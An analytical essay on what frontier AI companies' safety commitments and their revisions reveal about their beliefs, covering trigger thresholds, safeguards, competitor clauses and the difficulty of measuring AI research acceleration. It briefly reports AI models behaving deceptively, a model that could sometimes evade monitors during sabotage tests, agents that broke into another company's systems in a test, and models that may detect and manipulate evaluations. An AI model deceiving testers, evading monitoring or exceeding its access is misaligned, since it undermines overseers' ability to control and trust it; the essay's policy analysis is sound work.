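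Scholefield and colleagues leave much of the commitment open. They would let the institutes choose the computing threshold, and the earlier proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. They do not define an unacceptable risk. They also describe the test in two ways. In one, the institutes should "be convinced" that a model does not pose such a risk. In the other, a pause follows if the institutes "determine" that it does. A model that nobody can show to be either safe or dangerous fails the first test but does not trigger a pause under the second. Two governments could therefore sign with different rules in mind, as well as different forecasts.

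Still, a government's signature on this treaty would be stronger evidence of what it expects than a company's signature on a typical if-then commitment, because T would be much larger. Governments would have to accept audits, reporting by cloud providers, chip tracking and possibly inspections, ideally for military models too. Most of this would begin immediately, since companies already train models above all the thresholds in that range. A government that thought dangerous AI extremely unlikely would have little reason to agree. Scholefield and colleagues concede that the treaty may require policymakers and the public to change how they see the risk.

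They also recommend attracting signatories with trade and a share in AI's benefits, which would make it harder to infer a government's beliefs from its signature. A government that had to sign to sell its AI products abroad might do so whatever it thought about the danger. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China signed, but their signatures would not show that they agreed about when, or whether, a pause would come.

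### Would the triggers of 2020 have meant anything?

Some people who want an immediate pause offer a thought experiment in which AI developers had promised in 2020 to stop if a system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done such things, and development has continued. These people argue that companies should act as if they had made the promise, and pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and developers have put them in place. Their argument challenges the idea that we can infer people's beliefs from the conditions they set. If people carry on when their conditions are met, perhaps the conditions never expressed what they believed.

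A 2020 list written today can't show that anyone was insincere, though, because nobody made the promise. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, there was little discussion of if-then commitments before the first company policies in late 2023. Anyone who writes the list today also knows which items have come true. And in one of the experiments described in the previous section, people departed more often from strategies someone else had recommended than from those they had written themselves.

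Even so, many people who worried about AI in 2020 might well have accepted such a trigger. Would they have been wrong to carry on once a model met it? Ben, from the previous section, valued a pause at 25 once the capability was present, so he said he would accept one at a cost of 5. If the capability seems to arrive and he refuses to pause, an observer can't tell why from the refusal alone. He may never have meant what he said. He may have learned something that cut his estimate of the risk a pause would remove to a fifth of what it was, or less. The cost of pausing may have risen above 25. Or he may think that what arrived is not what he was worried about.

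The last explanation fits deceptive behaviour well. In the Asterisk article, both camps say that AI systems will remain misaligned on the current trajectory, meaning that they will not reliably act as people intend, and that tests will often miss it. Neither camp treats this alone as a reason to stop. The *AI 2027* camp thinks other controls can contain weaker systems, but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. On that view, deception is a warning in a weak model but could be catastrophic in a much stronger one. A trigger that mentions only deception doesn't distinguish between these cases.

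Triggers based on test scores have a similar weakness, because a model that passes an easy test may still be far from dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues report that the researcher Luca Righetti suggests starting from a result that would convince policymakers to step in, then working backwards to a practical test. Karnofsky's 2024 trigger comes closer to this than a test score does, because it names a real-world outcome.

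Supporters of the retroactive argument reply, reasonably, that anyone can call a trigger badly chosen after a model has met it, and that committing in advance is meant to prevent this. They also say that developers should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous rather than wait until it is definitely dangerous. If they are right, doubt about whether models met the 2020 triggers does not justify continuing.

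Nearly every capable model is potentially dangerous to some degree, so a rule to stop at the first sign of possible danger is close to a flat recommendation to pause. People who expect the danger late, or never, would not have signed that rule in 2020, but they could have signed one with a trigger closely tied to serious harm. A model that deceives its testers in an experiment does not obviously meet such a trigger.

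This reply defends people who carried on, but only if they had a view in 2020 about why the trigger marked a danger. Karnofsky's change of mind is one that readers can trace. He wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he had not favoured a pause a few years earlier. He said he changed his mind because existing models had become good enough to teach researchers a great deal, he could no longer rule out that slightly larger ones would be catastrophically dangerous, and security was far from ready. Readers can check each of these claims against events. If an author publishes only a trigger and then ignores it, readers cannot tell whether the author has learned something or is making an excuse.

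## What can be read from the commitments companies have published?

Most companies publish more than a trigger, which on its own would leave readers guessing at the reasons for it. Their frameworks name safeguards, sometimes explain them, and go through versions that readers can compare. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which came out in April.

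A company's choice of safeguards shows how it expects harm to happen, which the trigger alone often doesn't, because each safeguard works only against certain dangers. Better security for a model's weights protects against theft, and filters on its answers protect against misuse by customers, but neither does much about a model that sabotages its own developer.

### Weapons

All three companies have a trigger for models that help people with little expertise make weapons. Anthropic's covers a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's "High" trigger covers a model that gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Google's covers a model that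 gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm "at severe scale".

Anthropic promises to keep a set of protections it calls ASL-3 on such models. Classifiers screen for dangerous material, trusted users can get exemptions, and the company pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, or ways to get past a model's safeguards. OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. Google reviews its safeguards before an external release and recommends a security level it calls 2+, adapted from a five-level scale by RAND, an American research organization.

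Much of this protection is aimed at users, so the companies evidently expect an amateur to get help by asking a model rather than by stealing it. Google says it goes no higher than level 2+ because the people who would gain most from the model probably lack the skill to steal it. Anthropic reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it decided that its ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. The danger it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause that. Outsiders can dispute this reasoning, since a single thief could post the weights online for everyone, and Google itself says that a leak could be highly damaging.

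Anthropic's other weapons trigger concerns capable teams. It applies to a model that could replace the rare expertise whose scarcity Anthropic calls "the primary barrier" to developing new chemical and biological weapons. The footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that, without the model, would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The trigger therefore includes an empirical claim about what holds such teams back. Someone who thought they fail for lack of materials or laboratory practice would not expect the model to make much difference.

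Anthropic lists two responses to each trigger: what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For new weapons, it plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advise policymakers. It recommends much more for the industry, probably including RAND level 4 security. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, describes level 4 as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Anthropic therefore seems to believe that containing this danger takes more than it has promised. An ordinary if-then commitment, with only one list of safeguards, would not show that gap. But a recommendation binds Anthropic less than a promise does, so it is weaker evidence of conviction.

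OpenAI's "Critical" trigger covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make one from start to finish without human help. OpenAI would halt further development of such a model until it had specified good enough safeguards. A halt is expensive, so OpenAI evidently took the danger seriously. But the commitment doesn't show what OpenAI thought would contain such a model, because OpenAI had not yet worked that out.

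### Cyberattacks

Google expects well-resourced states to want a model that can greatly assist cyberattacks. It still recommends only level 2+ security, because it thinks automated defences and social adaptation would limit the damage if the model were stolen. It concludes that higher security, with its "costs to innovation", is likely not warranted. That conclusion depends on how much Google minds slower innovation, as well as on how well it thinks the defences would work.

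Google's explanation involves an outsider with a stolen model, but OpenAI also worries that the model itself might act against the company. OpenAI's High trigger for cybersecurity is a model that removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses such a model widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. OpenAI's reason is that a model that was good at hacking and could work alone for long periods might get around the company's isolation and monitoring, and so undermine its ability to track every other risk.

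The Critical trigger for cybersecurity is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Here too the framework called for a halt until OpenAI had specified safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, met this trigger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra did meet it and described the safeguards that the framework had left unspecified. They had to stop people from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and contain Astra if it took harmful action by itself. OpenAI applied the second requirement during development as well as after release.

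These safeguards delayed OpenAI's work and raised its computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in some training and a longer hold on the largest planned run, and estimates that monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work being monitored. OpenAI's acceptance of such large burdens is better evidence that it feared what its models might do on their own than any wording from 2025. Besides the trigger, OpenAI also cited an earlier test in which other AI agents at the company had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

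When OpenAI released Astra two days later, its *Safety overview* (2026) called training the model to behave well the primary means of preventing misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. It also reported that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to attempt sabotage. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. That proposal has no capability trigger. Someone who read only the 2025 framework would have an outdated picture of what OpenAI believes.

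Anthropic has no trigger for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that its earlier policy described cyberattacks as under "active assessment" and that Anthropic removed the reference without explanation in the 2026 rewrite.

### Automated research and misalignment

Anthropic's trigger for automated AI research is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that a set of models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if an ordinary year multiplies the effective computing power behind the best models by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

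OpenAI's High trigger is a model that helps the company as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would. Its Critical trigger is either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. Google has one trigger for AI progress that is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI, and a higher one for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost. All three companies think the main danger is speed, since defences and oversight might not keep up with later advances.

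Companies' triggers have to be compared together with the safeguards attached to them. Anthropic sets its trigger at double speed and OpenAI sets its Critical trigger at five times. OpenAI would halt development at that point, while Anthropic plans to log and analyse all its critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, and publish Risk Reports that at least one outside expert reviews. A company that attaches a more burdensome safeguard will set its trigger higher, even if it holds the same beliefs, so Anthropic's lower trigger doesn't show that it fears acceleration more than OpenAI does. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic decided in November 2026 that it had met this trigger, a decision that did not by itself oblige the company to stop.

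Anthropic stated how confident it was of completing one of the plans attached to this trigger. In February 2026, it set itself the goal of becoming as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it had "moderate confidence" of doing this by January 2027 and finished in October, so readers can compare the prediction with the result. For its triggers, Anthropic doesn't estimate how likely the danger is or how well the safeguards would work.

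Anthropic and Google also have triggers for models that might work against their developers. Anthropic's applies when people rely heavily on AI systems with access to sensitive assets and it is "plausible" that these systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Google's applies when it "cannot rule out" that a model would significantly undermine human control. Both are easier to meet than the weapons triggers, which require the model to give real help. One explanation is that the companies doubt they could prove this danger in time. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become able to detect and manipulate tests, and may later write much of the analysis people use to judge them. Another explanation is that the first safeguards require little work. Anthropic promises to report on its models' abilities and its monitoring, and Google promises to assess the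 risk periodically and add protections if it finds the risk unacceptable.

### How revisions help

A company's values and costs usually change more slowly than its information does. So when a company moves a trigger, a natural explanation is that its beliefs have changed, and it may say what changed.

Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for models that showed low-level autonomy, including the ability to replicate (roughly, to copy themselves and keep themselves running). In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this trigger with a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require the stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had adopted the old trigger in "an attempt to establish some threshold" while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that replication at the levels it had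 first considered did not require ASL-3.

The 2023 trigger was partly a placeholder, so it did not show that Anthropic thought low-level autonomy was dangerous. Anthropic also lost confidence in the sixfold safety buffer that its first policy had included. It dropped the buffer, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough for anyone to say precisely how large one should be.

The other two companies later changed how they treat autonomy as well. In April 2025, OpenAI put autonomous replication among its "Research Categories", which it studies but does not track as closely. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists autonomy as one of that framework's domains, but Google's current version has no such domain. Anthropic and OpenAI made very similar edits based on different beliefs. Anthropic thought the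 capability was not dangerous enough at the levels it had named, while OpenAI thought nobody understood the threat well enough yet.

Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its commitments in February 2026 without giving a reason, so Williams and Freund could only suggest that it may have come to think them unlikely to result in catastrophe. OpenAI had demoted them in 2025, explaining that building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and materials that are hard to get, and that it could not fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It still counted these weapons among the capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, and said it would prioritize research on the nuclear ones. If Anthropic had the same reason as OpenAI, the guess by Williams and Freund is wrong. Anthropic may instead have removed them as legal bookkeeping, since it covers any further legal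 requirements in separate documents. Google still has a trigger that includes both kinds of weapon.

Inferring OpenAI's beliefs from the dangers it leaves out is risky, because OpenAI sets a trigger only for a danger that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A danger that OpenAI thought likely and terrible would still get no trigger if nobody could measure it.

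OpenAI dropped persuasion for a different reason. Its 2023 framework had tracked a model's power to persuade, but in 2025 the company decided that this did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and quoted the old Critical threshold, which described content that could move "almost anyone" to act on a belief. His objection is a good one, because a model like that could plausibly cause severe harm on any definition. OpenAI's explanation fits everyday political persuasion better than it fits the extreme case in the old threshold.

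Google, meanwhile, kept an "exploratory" trigger for harmful manipulation, with a modest safeguard, while OpenAI dropped its trigger. The two companies give similar explanations, so this difference may not reflect a disagreement about the danger. Google thinks that manipulation does harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself, and it uses this to argue against costly security.

Anthropic has also reworded triggers since its rewrite. In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had a trigger for models that could significantly help with new weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. Since May, potential damage comparable to Covid-19 has been enough, but the model must be able to substitute for a rare specialist. Anthropic said only that it wanted the trigger to match the threat better. The new wording shows that Anthropic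 thinks the threat is a well-funded team that lacks one expert.

Anthropic was more forthcoming about automated research. In July it considered a case in which AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress run out, so the overall pace stays the same. It decided that this would not meet the trigger, because the trend might well continue. So Anthropic is worried specifically about a feedback loop of accelerating progress, which it admits it has found hard to define.

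Google DeepMind made its framework more cautious in April 2026. It added a lower tier of triggers, which suggests that it had come to see significant risks below its existing thresholds. It also raised its security standard for misuse, and *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (an outside analysis) notes that the additions address both insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had decided that its own standard did not need to cover sophisticated insiders.

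### What companies expect of their rivals

Chen, in the earlier example, took the danger seriously but thought a pause would remove little of it, perhaps because other developers would carry on. Competitor clauses are relevant to this belief because companies use them to state how their safeguards depend on what their rivals do.

METR's 2023 exception covered any developer that judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and admitted that its own was unsafe. Anthropic's first policy had a narrower exception. Williams and Freund quote a note that allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when "a clearly bad actor" was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it. A company that expected to face careless competitors routinely would be unlikely to write so narrow an exception.

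The second policy, in October 2024, broadened the condition. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. An ordinary competitor could now meet the condition, which had previously required a bad actor heading for catastrophe.

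Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy sets out three scenarios. In one, Anthropic has or is about to have a model that meets the automated-research trigger, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In another, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or is about to have such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then at least match their overall protection, and delay until it can. In the third, a single competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but might not delay.

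None of these covers a close race in which some competitor is careless. In such cases Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to. It says that if one developer paused while careless ones carried on, the world might end up less safe. It also says that no such situation had arisen, but that one "looks likely enough that we want to prepare for it". This position resembles Chen's answers, in that she refused an ordinary pause but accepted a more expensive one that was certain to work, and Anthropic promises to delay where a delay is most likely to reduce the total risk.

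The same promises would suit a company that mainly wanted to protect its business. A developer loses few customers by waiting if it has a clear lead or if its rivals are waiting too. In a close race with a careless rival, waiting does the least for safety and loses the most business. The appendix cannot show whether safety or business mattered more to Anthropic, because both favor the same choice in every scenario.

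Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with high safeguards and might loosen them if competitors did not adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with lower safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. With perfect information about competitors, the two policies could lead to much the same behaviour. But when Anthropic can't tell what competitors are doing, the old policy keeps safeguards high and the new one leaves them lower. This difference matters a great deal because Anthropic expects to lack that information in many cases.

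Whether a company should start with high or low safeguards depends partly on how much it trusts its rivals to be careful. Suppose Anthropic does not know whether its rivals are careful. If they are, low safeguards do 3 units of harm. If they aren't, high safeguards cost 1 unit and bring little benefit. High safeguards are then better if the chance that rivals are careful is above one in four. A company that switches to starting with low safeguards may have lost confidence in its rivals. It may also have revised its estimate of the harm or the cost, perhaps after finding out how expensive the next safeguards would be.

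OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, but the clause sets more conditions than that. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that another developer has released or developed a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it says publicly that it is doing so, and if it remains more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's 2024 clause could apply based on a forecast that a rival was about to pass a threshold, but OpenAI's requires confirmation that a rival has already developed or released such a system.

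When OpenAI's safety advisers make routine judgments about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they also consider the risk that other companies' models already pose. The framework does not apply the clause's conditions, such as a public announcement, to these judgments.

Google treats rivals in a similar way but has no separate emergency provision. If other public models are equally capable and have few protections, Google considers the added risk from releasing its own model likely to be low. Its security may be adequate if it matches what other developers apply, whereas OpenAI's clause requires OpenAI's protections to remain stronger than those of other developers. Google also states the belief behind this approach, that its recommended security levels will be effective only if the whole field adopts them.

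Each clause has at least one possible explanation besides the belief it suggests. Nobody has shown that any of the explanations in the last column is correct.

| Clause | Belief it suggests | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2023: a developer may continue if rivals are dangerous and it admits its own scaling is unsafe | One developer's restraint may achieve little | Bargaining: companies might reject a policy with no way out |
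| Anthropic, 2023: loosen only in an "extreme emergency" | Rivals rarely justify weaker safeguards | Cost: strict promises about distant models were cheap |
| Anthropic, 2024: may loosen if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Ordinary competitors may be careless | Internal bargaining: a compromise between cautious and competitive staff |
| Anthropic, 2026: delay if clearly ahead or if rivals are careful | Delay reduces risk mainly in those cases | Cost: delay loses more business in a close race |
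| OpenAI, 2025: may adjust if a rival lacks comparable safeguards | A dangerous rival model makes OpenAI's own safeguards less useful | Cost: strict safeguards could drive customers to the rival |
| Google, 2026: rivals' protections count in every assessment | Safeguards work only if the whole field adopts them | Law: wide discretion makes a breach harder to prove |

Law is a less likely explanation for the other two companies' clauses, because neither company needs its voluntary policy to cover its legal duties. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for those duties, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Cost is harder to rule out, because delay costs a company more in the same situations where delaying alone would achieve least.

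### One text, many authors

Several people and groups shape a company's commitments, though this reading has so far treated each company as a single person with a set of beliefs. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. At OpenAI, a group of leaders from across the company reviews the descriptions of each threat and recommends safeguards, top management decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced its five criteria, and that two of its internal reports parallel Anthropic's.

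A group like this can publish a set of beliefs that none of its members holds. Imagine that Ana, Ben and Chen are directors of an AI company and want to publish their reasons for a pause, settling each number by majority. Ana and Chen put the chance that the capability arrives soon at 0.9. Ben and Chen put the chance of catastrophe, if it does, at 0.5. Ana and Ben think a pause would remove half the risk. The statement therefore contains 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, which with a loss of 100 make a pause worth 22.5. Yet Ana and Chen each think it is worth 2.25, and Ben 2.5. A reader could work out the beliefs in the text perfectly and be wrong about everyone who wrote it. (Philosophers know this kind of result as the discursive dilemma.)

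Members of a group can also agree on a trigger without discussing the numbers. One may want a trigger for automated research because she fears losing control of AI, and another because he fears that a rival state will steal the model. Anthropic's recommendations for that trigger address both fears. They include security against well-resourced thieves, evidence that models have no dangerous goals, and controls on the company's own staff "up to and including the company's CEO". The list shows which dangers somebody at Anthropic thought important enough to include, but not how any one person ranks them.

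Beliefs are easier to identify in an essay by one person. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explains why he considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed this. He nonetheless wants the industry to slow down. He also thinks companies copy good behaviour. He asks new recruits to tell the firms they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those firms then nearly always take more interest in those practices.

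These views would explain why Anthropic promises to match careful competitors but not to hold back alone. But the board has to approve the policy changes Amodei proposes. The directors may have accepted Appendix A because they share his view of competitors, or because they thought a stricter promise would put the company at a disadvantage.

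## Can anyone tell when the trigger has been met?

A trigger can show what a company fears, but to learn whether the company meant its commitment, readers have to see what it does once a model meets the trigger. They can do that only if someone can tell when a model has met it. Anthropic's own researchers were unsure whether models had met two of its triggers, one for biological weapons and one for automated AI research, and outsiders had less evidence than they did.

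### Biological weapons and the grey zone

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It acted because it could no longer convincingly rule out that the model could help an amateur make a weapon, although it had not shown that the model could do so.

This way of deciding dates from the policy's second version. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance. According to the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company replaced these in October 2024 with a requirement to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from each trigger. Under such a requirement, a company must apply the safeguards as soon as it can no longer make that case, even if it can't make a good case that the model is dangerous.

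The grey zone between those two points is the range of evidence in which a developer can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. When Anthropic announced the rewrite of its policy in February 2026, it used biology as its example. Its models had enough biological knowledge to pass most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so the tests no longer gave a strong reason to think the risk was low. They didn't give a strong reason to think it was high either, because a model that answers questions well may still be little use to someone who can't keep a cell culture alive.

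Better experiments reduce uncertainty about whether a trigger has been met, but only slowly. Suppose a company adopts Karnofsky's trigger, a more than 10 percent chance that a novice with the model would succeed. It has 50 novices use the model to attempt harmless laboratory work of about the right difficulty, and three finish. The best estimate is 6 percent, below the trigger. But with so few successes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 16 percent, so the true figure could easily be above or below the trigger. At the same success rate, the company would need well over 200 novices to bring the top of the interval below 10 percent. Even then, it would have to assume that the harmless work was as hard as the real task.

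Anthropic looked for stronger evidence by supporting what it called an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do physical laboratory work instead of answering questions. The announcement gave no figures, but Anthropic described the results as still ambiguous. One problem was that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A trial whose results arrive after a newer model is out can show that the newer model is dangerous, but can hardly show that it is safe. If last year's model helped novices a great deal, this year's probably helps at least as much. But if last year's model helped very little, we learn little about this year's, which may be more capable. A developer whose models keep improving may therefore never get out of the grey zone unless a trial shows that its models are dangerous.

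How much does the activation reveal about what Anthropic believed? Let q be the chance, in the company's view, that the model meets the trigger. If the safeguards bring a benefit B when it does and cost S either way, a company that weighs the two will activate them when

q × B > S

If B is 10 and S is 5, q has to be above 50 percent. If S is only 0.5, q has to be above just 5 percent. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, which suggests that its position was nearer to the second case. The activation may have shown only that Anthropic thought the chance that Claude could help people build weapons was too high to ignore. It was not enough to conclude that Claude could do so.

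Anthropic had hoped that when a model reached a trigger, the company could show its evidence to governments and competitors and argue that everyone should adopt the same safeguards. Instead, it found preset capability levels to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a trigger, but Anthropic could not say whether they had passed it, and its doubts made its case to others weak. It gave this as one reason for restructuring the policy, along with a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of meeting the later requirements alone.

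Outsiders also had trouble telling whether the "then" part was in place. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its Risk Report of August 2026. From the activation in May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on chats with the company's contractors. For those eleven months, anyone following the announcements would have believed that the safeguard was complete.

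### What has to double

Anthropic has revised the definition of its trigger for automated research twice since February 2026, even though the trigger concerns the pace of progress, which might seem easier to measure than a novice's chance of making a weapon.

In the February version, Anthropic would consider the trigger met once a model could achieve in one year what had taken two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Readers pointed out that this was unclear, and Anthropic acknowledged that it could mean either that AI doubled the rate at which AI capabilities improve or that AI doubled researchers' productivity.

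These conditions are very different, as the policy's own example shows. In an ordinary year, the 9-fold "effective scaleup" comes from using 3 times as much computing power and getting 3 times as much out of each unit through better methods. In a doubled year, the scaleup is 81-fold. If computing power still grows only 3-fold that year, better methods have to supply the other 27-fold, which is three years of improvements in method (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

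They would have to become far more than twice as productive to do that. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In her simple model, improvements in method depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so tripling the pace of improvement takes 9 times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she puts the requirement at 4 to 9 times when the acceleration begins. The requirement then grows because the easy discoveries run out sooner, and she guesses it may now be about 10 times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times.

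In the same model, if AI merely doubled researchers' productivity, methods would improve about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and the year's scaleup would be about 14-fold. So readers would have expected Anthropic to declare the trigger met at 14-fold if they took the February wording to be about productivity, and at 81-fold if they took it to be about progress.

In April, Anthropic settled on progress as the measure. It also replaced the old baseline, the record from 2018 to 2024, with the pace it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to research. The July revision added a comparison with the fastest pace Anthropic had sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

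| Version | What has to double | Compared with | If the trend continues, even greater acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | The progress that a model could produce in a year | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | Not mentioned |
| April 2026 | The rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities, observed or expected | The rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | "could" follow |
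| July 2026 | The same | That rate, and also the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI | "seems likely" to follow |

The April baseline is itself a belief, since nobody can observe a year in which Anthropic's researchers work without AI. Suppose Anthropic thinks that progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI's help, and that AI has kept it at 9-fold. The pace has then doubled by the April baseline, because a 9-fold gain is two successive 3-fold gains, but not by the July wording, because 9-fold is the old pace. The July version is therefore harder to meet. It is also somewhat easier to check, since one of its two baselines is a pace that actually occurred.

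But the policy does not give a number for either baseline, and the 9 and the 81 are only an example. Anthropic's 2025 policy put average progress from 2018 to 2024 at about 35-fold a year, so two years' progress in one year would have been roughly 1,000-fold. An outsider applying the trigger would need Anthropic's data to choose a baseline.

### From "not yet" to "met"

Anthropic had been finding such triggers harder to rule out since well before the summer. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet an earlier trigger, which concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it added that being confident of this was getting more difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". So it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than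 Opus 4.5. It had handled biology the same way, adding a safeguard without determining whether its commitment required one.

The February Risk Report included a section on the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. In May, METR (2026) published an external review of that section and an updated review that anticipated changes to the public report. The next Risk Report, published in August, covered models up to 15 July. According to Zinner, it put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner also reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI was a key factor in keeping progress fast since then.

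METR, which had access to a private version of that report, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

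Anthropic's statement was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold. In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 means a scaleup of about 76-fold in a year, compared with 81-fold for an acceleration of 2.

No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish an acceleration of 1.97 from one of 2. METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled came from an 11-week investigation, with access to data on unreleased models and interviews with about 15 employees. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.1 would be an 11-fold scaleup, and an acceleration of 2.9 would be nearly 600-fold. Much of the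 evidence also came from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent research as a whole.

The cause of the acceleration was also uncertain, and the trigger depends on it. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, but that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Under the July wording, if progress sped up in late 2025 for reasons unrelated to AI and stayed that fast for three generations of models, the faster pace would become the baseline, and Anthropic would have to double it again to meet the trigger.

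Outsiders could see only part of this evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company sped up its research would also be useful to its rivals. But readers therefore cannot check the trigger that matters most to Anthropic's policy without information that Anthropic considers too dangerous or too valuable to release.

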